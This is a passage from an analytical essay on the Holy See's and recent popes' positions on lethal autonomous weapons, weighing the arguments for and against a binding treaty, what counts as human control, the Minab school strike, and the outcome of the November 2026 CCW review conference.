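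The point in *Antiqua et Nova* about war as a last resort offers a better reply to Arkin on civilian deaths. Arkin's argument concerns the number of civilians who die in a given attack. If governments went to war more often because they risked fewer of their own soldiers, more civilians could die in total even though each attack killed fewer. Nobody knows whether this would happen. Remotely piloted drones already lower the risk to the side that uses them, so autonomy might not lower it much further.

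The Catholic case does not depend on these predictions. Francis said that an ethical decision takes account of values and duties as well as outcomes, and Tomasi had said in 2014 that even software able to comply with the law would not be enough. On this view it is wrong to let a machine choose to kill a person, even if it would make fewer mistakes than a human. The position is consistent, but if Arkin turned out to be right, some civilians would die because a human being had made the decision. Neither Francis at the G7 nor Gallagher at the Security Council said how he would justify those deaths to the victims' families.

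Part of the conflict might be avoidable. Arkin proposed software that would block unlawful attacks, and an army could install it on a drone with a human pilot. The software could block a strike but never start one, so it would protect some civilians from the pilot's errors while leaving the decision to kill with the pilot.

### Pope Leo XIV on weapons and AI law

Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour (Pope Leo XIV, 2026, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*). An encyclical is among the most important teaching documents a pope can issue and carries more authority than a departmental note such as *Antiqua et Nova*.

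Leo kept the central claim of Francis's argument. "Moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation, for it involves conscience," he writes, in a passage the USCCB quotes when explaining the encyclical's teaching on warfare. Francis had located the ability to decide in the human heart, and Leo makes much the same point with the more familiar word "conscience." Neither pope would accept a more accurate targeting program as a substitute for human moral judgment.

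JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons* reports that when Leo presented the encyclical on 25 May, he also warned of "increasingly autonomous weapons systems practically beyond human reach to govern effectively". Gallagher and Francis had mostly worried about human control over a weapon or an attack. Leo's wording suggests a broader fear that governments may become unable to regulate these weapons at all. If so, a treaty agreed after armies had adopted them might come too late, which is a stronger reason for an immediate moratorium than any Gallagher gave.

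Pope Leo said that conversations with industry leaders, including "very troubling voices" who warned about autonomous weapons, had convinced him that AI "needs to be disarmed", according to the St. Louis Review. The phrase could mean keeping AI out of weapons altogether, which would go far beyond Gallagher's requests, or ending only its most dangerous military uses.

Leo has also addressed civilian AI. On 21 August 2026 he told a network of Catholic legislators that AI raised "one of the defining questions of our age" (Pope Leo XIV, 2026, *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*). The National Catholic Reporter quotes him as calling for independent oversight and laws that protect privacy and fundamental rights. He also warned that poorer nations could come to depend on richer ones for the technology. Gallagher's proposed AI organisation might have reduced that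 dependence.

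## The dispute over a binding treaty and human control

By May 2026, 130 states had said they supported a binding instrument to prohibit or regulate autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026). Gallagher's call for a treaty on LAWS matched this majority position. Russia, the United States and several other military powers either oppose a treaty or want to wait, and the CCW's consensus rule allows any one of them to block it.

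### The case for a treaty

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly called for states to conclude a treaty by 2026. *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that they repeated the appeal in August 2026. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes their warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting people autonomously. They also argued that weapons technology was advancing faster than the law, and that the CCW review conference in November offered the clearest path to negotiations.

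Since 2021 the Red Cross has proposed that the treaty ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the kinds of target and the area and duration of an attack, and require that a person be able to intervene. Under these rules, the hunting drone might be lawful on a short flight over an empty desert, but would not be over farmland with people in the fields.

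This is a stronger case than the moral argument alone, because a government can accept it without believing that machines can never judge. Engineers would know what they may build before an army spends money on it, and allied armies could follow the same limits.

### How the Holy See made its demand more specific

Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's observer in Geneva, told the CCW expert group in March 2024 that human beings must stay in control of decisions (Merlo, *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*, 2024). That August he asked for a binding instrument and, in the meantime, an immediate moratorium (Catholic News World, *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban*, 2024). Gallagher first used the word "immediate" in New York a year later.

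Balestrero complained that armies were testing new weapons on real battlefields, according to the National Catholic Register. He also welcomed a growing "conscience publique" about the use of AI in weapons, according to the Holy See's text, alluding to the Martens Clause that Jurkovič had cited in 2019. But he did not oppose research that helps identify and eliminate unlawful systems (Aleteia's *Holy See calls on UN to end AI weapons development* (2024)). That exception could be hard to police, since an army that tests whether a drone can tell soldiers from farmers also learns how to improve it.

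In autumn 2024 the Holy See's mission in New York backed Guterres's call for a treaty by 2026 to prohibit LAWS "that function without human control or oversight", and it supported a prohibition by 2026 again in May 2025. In September 2025 Gallagher asked the Security Council for an instrument with no date and no explicit ban, which was less than his own diplomats had asked for four months earlier.

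Archbishop Gabriele Caccia, who then led the Holy See Mission, restored both points in a statement published by the mission and dated 17 October 2025. He urged states to conclude a treaty prohibiting LAWS by 2026. He said that these weapons "transgress" every legal, security, humanitarian and ethical boundary, whereas Gallagher had spoken only of concerns.

The Holy See made its most specific demand in CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10, a position paper for the November 2026 review conference. The paper is dated 19 November, the day before the conference was due to end, according to Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026). Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the paper's main request, a moratorium on developing and using LAWS, with "a clear and specific prohibition" on those that target human beings or "can be expected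 to cause accidental human casualties". A binding instrument would regulate the rest, as InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) explains.

The Holy See's test of accidental casualties would rule out any autonomous weapon expected to cause even one accidental death. This is stricter than the present law of war, which forbids only excessive harm to civilians. A system that shoots down missiles over open sea could pass the test. The hunting drone would probably fail wherever civilians use the roads. It is less clear whether the drone "targets human beings", because its software looks for trucks but its makers know that trucks have drivers.

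The paper also explains that the miscalculation Gallagher feared might arise from "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions," which could cause rapid escalation. For example, two armies might each program their drones to return fire, and one false alarm could set off a series of attacks before any officer understood what was happening.

InfoVaticana adds that the paper revived the proposal for an international AI organisation, which would supervise the development of these systems. Neither Putzer nor Gallagher had given the organisation that role. If InfoVaticana describes the paper correctly, the Holy See has begun to address the lack of enforcement.

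### The case against a treaty, or for waiting

The most common argument against a treaty is that the law already covers these weapons. The United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with international humanitarian law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Russia, too, has long told the CCW that existing humanitarian law is enough. India has called a treaty premature.

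The United States has also argued that autonomy can save civilians. In a 2018 working paper for the CCW expert group, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, it described how automated target identification and better guidance could make strikes more accurate, and asked states to encourage such innovation and not to "stigmatize or ban" it. This is close to Arkin's argument, and an overly broad ban could stop an army from replacing an inaccurate shell with a more accurate munition.

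South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Israel and the United Kingdom also resisted binding rules in November 2026, according to two EU diplomats cited in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). The positions of France and Germany are less clear. In October, both joined 48 other states in asking for a strict negotiating mandate. A month later, the Guardian counted them among the states favouring a non-binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Stanciuc reports that France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts and that Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Both may have wanted a treaty but been willing to accept a weaker agreement.

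Few governments vote against action on LAWS in the General Assembly. The Assembly's first resolution on the subject, in December 2023, passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it and the United States voted in favour. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, so a yes vote did not commit any state to a treaty. When the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a further resolution in November 2025, 156 states supported it and 5 states, including the United States, opposed it. In October 2026, 163 states backed that year's resolution, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups.

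### Whether existing law is enough

Governments on both sides accept that humanitarian law applies to LAWS but disagree about what it requires of the people who use them. The United States holds that the law binds people, not weapons, so a commander may use a machine to comply with it. The Holy See argues in its 2026 paper that distinction and proportionality require human virtues that no machine can replace. If that is right, the law already rests on the assumption that a person will make these judgments, though it has no explicit rule to that effect for autonomous weapons.

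Suppose the crew launches the hunting drone at noon and it hits a truck at two o'clock. If the launch counts as the attack, the crew must weigh the expected harm to civilians at noon. Someone should do so at two o'clock if the strike counts as the attack, but nobody does. A government that opposes a treaty can reply that a crew unable to judge the risk is already breaking the law. But each army decides for itself when its crews know enough, and it usually keeps its legal reviews of new weapons secret. A treaty could set a common standard for what crews must know.

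Caccia's statement creates a difficulty for the Holy See, because opponents of a treaty could ask why states need a new law if LAWS already transgress every legal boundary. A treaty could still add duties even if some uses of LAWS are already illegal, as happened with chemical weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of poison gas, and in 1993 states agreed on a further treaty that banned making and storing it and created an inspectorate.

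### What counts as human control

The US Defense Department requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer who had studied the hunting drone's profile, its test results and the area might meet that standard before launch. The Holy See's 2026 paper calls for "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", which seems to require more attention to the particular attack. Neither standard specifies how much an operator must know or how long they must have to think.

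Balthasar (2026) argues in *Why ‘human control’ over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds* that oversight has to cover a weapon's whole lifecycle. For the hunting drone, that would include choosing the pictures that train its software and testing it in dust or snow. This is sensible, because an operator cannot correct a hidden flaw in a few seconds. But an army could misuse the idea by claiming that careful design made up for having nobody watch the attack. People would have to control the strike as well as the design.

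### The school in Minab

A strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab in February 2026 shows how much depends on these definitions, though Gallagher did not cite it. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the strike killed about 120 children at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran. Maven, Palantir's targeting system, helped to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

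Accounts of the cause differ. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

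If a person did choose to fire, the weapon was not a LAWS, so neither Gallagher's moratorium nor the prohibition in the 2026 paper would have applied. His demand that life-and-death decisions stay under meaningful human control might have applied, depending on what the person who approved the strike knew and how long they had to check it. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian cites media reports that the US military aims for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If 100 officers shared that work, each would have six minutes per decision. An officer could perhaps confirm a tank in a field in that time, but could hardly find out whether a building on an old list has become a school.

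Old intelligence can also lead to deaths without AI. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after US planners relied on outdated maps. If old data alone caused the deaths in Minab, better checks on the data would have helped more than a rule about autonomy. If officers trusted a computer's recommendation and ignored warnings, the case supports the Holy See's view that formal approval is not enough. Even then, a treaty limited to LAWS would not address the problem unless it also set standards for human decisions that rely on AI.

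The law of war already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, so opponents of a treaty can argue that states should respond to Minab by enforcing existing rules rather than writing new ones. But nine months after Minab, the official findings were still not public, which gives little reason to trust states to enforce those rules on themselves.

### Whether a pause would hold

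A moratorium is hard to check because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and a software update might quickly turn one into the other. Inspectors would need access to targeting code, which armies are unlikely to grant. A treaty could require secure records of who approved each strike, but a state that broke the rules would have a strong incentive to hide or falsify them.

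States have agreed on weapons bans without inspections before, with mixed results. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention on biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme. States have largely respected the protocol on blinding lasers, but those lasers offered armies little they could not achieve by other means. Autonomy offers them more, because an autonomous drone can finish its attack despite radio jamming that might make a piloted one useless. An army that observed Gallagher's moratorium while its enemy ignored it could lose soldiers and territory.

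This is probably the best argument against an immediate moratorium, and recent events support it. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined it. But the Guardian listed Ukraine among the states that supported or were willing to accept a new CCW protocol on LAWS. Although Ukraine was at war with Russia and had much to gain from autonomous drones, it evidently did not think every binding rule would be a military disaster. Still, a protocol that restricts some uses would constrain an army much less than a complete pause.

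Waiting also has a drawback, because once armies have bought the weapons and trained with them, a ban will mean giving up something they rely on. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have already had limited use but have not been widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

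### Whether AI in general needs international rules

Gallagher spoke at a Security Council debate in September 2025 that covered much more than weapons. Guterres said humanity's fate could not be left to an algorithm and asked for a ban on LAWS that work without human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He preferred to rely on sovereign nations and cooperation between them.

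The US objection has some force against a single world regulator, which might be slow and give repressive governments a say over research elsewhere, but less against a treaty on one kind of weapon. States could agree to ban machines that hunt people and still leave hospital software to national law. Gallagher's requests in September 2025 were compatible with that arrangement.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established two bodies on non-military AI, neither of which can make binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who assess research on AI's effects, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments exchange views. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The two bodies could advise a poor country about medical software, but they would not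 provide the technology sharing that Gallagher wanted from the organisation he proposed in 2023.

The UN is taking up military AI separately from LAWS. Human Rights Watch reported that states would hold their first UN discussion of it in June 2026, on the "opportunities and challenges" of its use by armed forces. This broad topic could include systems such as Maven, which a treaty on LAWS might leave out.

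### The review conference of November 2026

The Geneva talks had made some progress before the conference opened. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the CCW expert group agreed in September on a text defining LAWS. The 50 states that called for a mandate in October wanted a draft protocol within a year, after 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for that timetable.

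When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia immediately objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. In a video message, Guterres asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

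A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had the support of a clear majority early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates weakened it:

- By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly spell out existing law.
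- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still said "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, but left open whether the result would be binding.
- By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference was due to end on 20 November, but the parties adopted the final text early the next morning. They agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on LAWS, and the expert group will report in 2028. The resulting rules could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The Holy See obtained neither a moratorium nor a ban, and the text does not commit the parties to the binding instrument Gallagher requested in 2023.

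Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, holds both Russia and the United States responsible. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering but said the US delegates had looked for a text everyone could accept. The two accounts are compatible, because the United States could work for an agreement while insisting that it stay non-binding. Stanciuc reports that, according to a Brazilian diplomat who spoke to Politico, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

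Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it negatively. The Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the result. The agreement keeps Russia and the United States in the talks, but either can block a binding text again in 2028.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate such a treaty within 15 months. The General Assembly could convene a negotiating conference, as it did for nuclear weapons, but Russia and the United States could again refuse to join the treaty.
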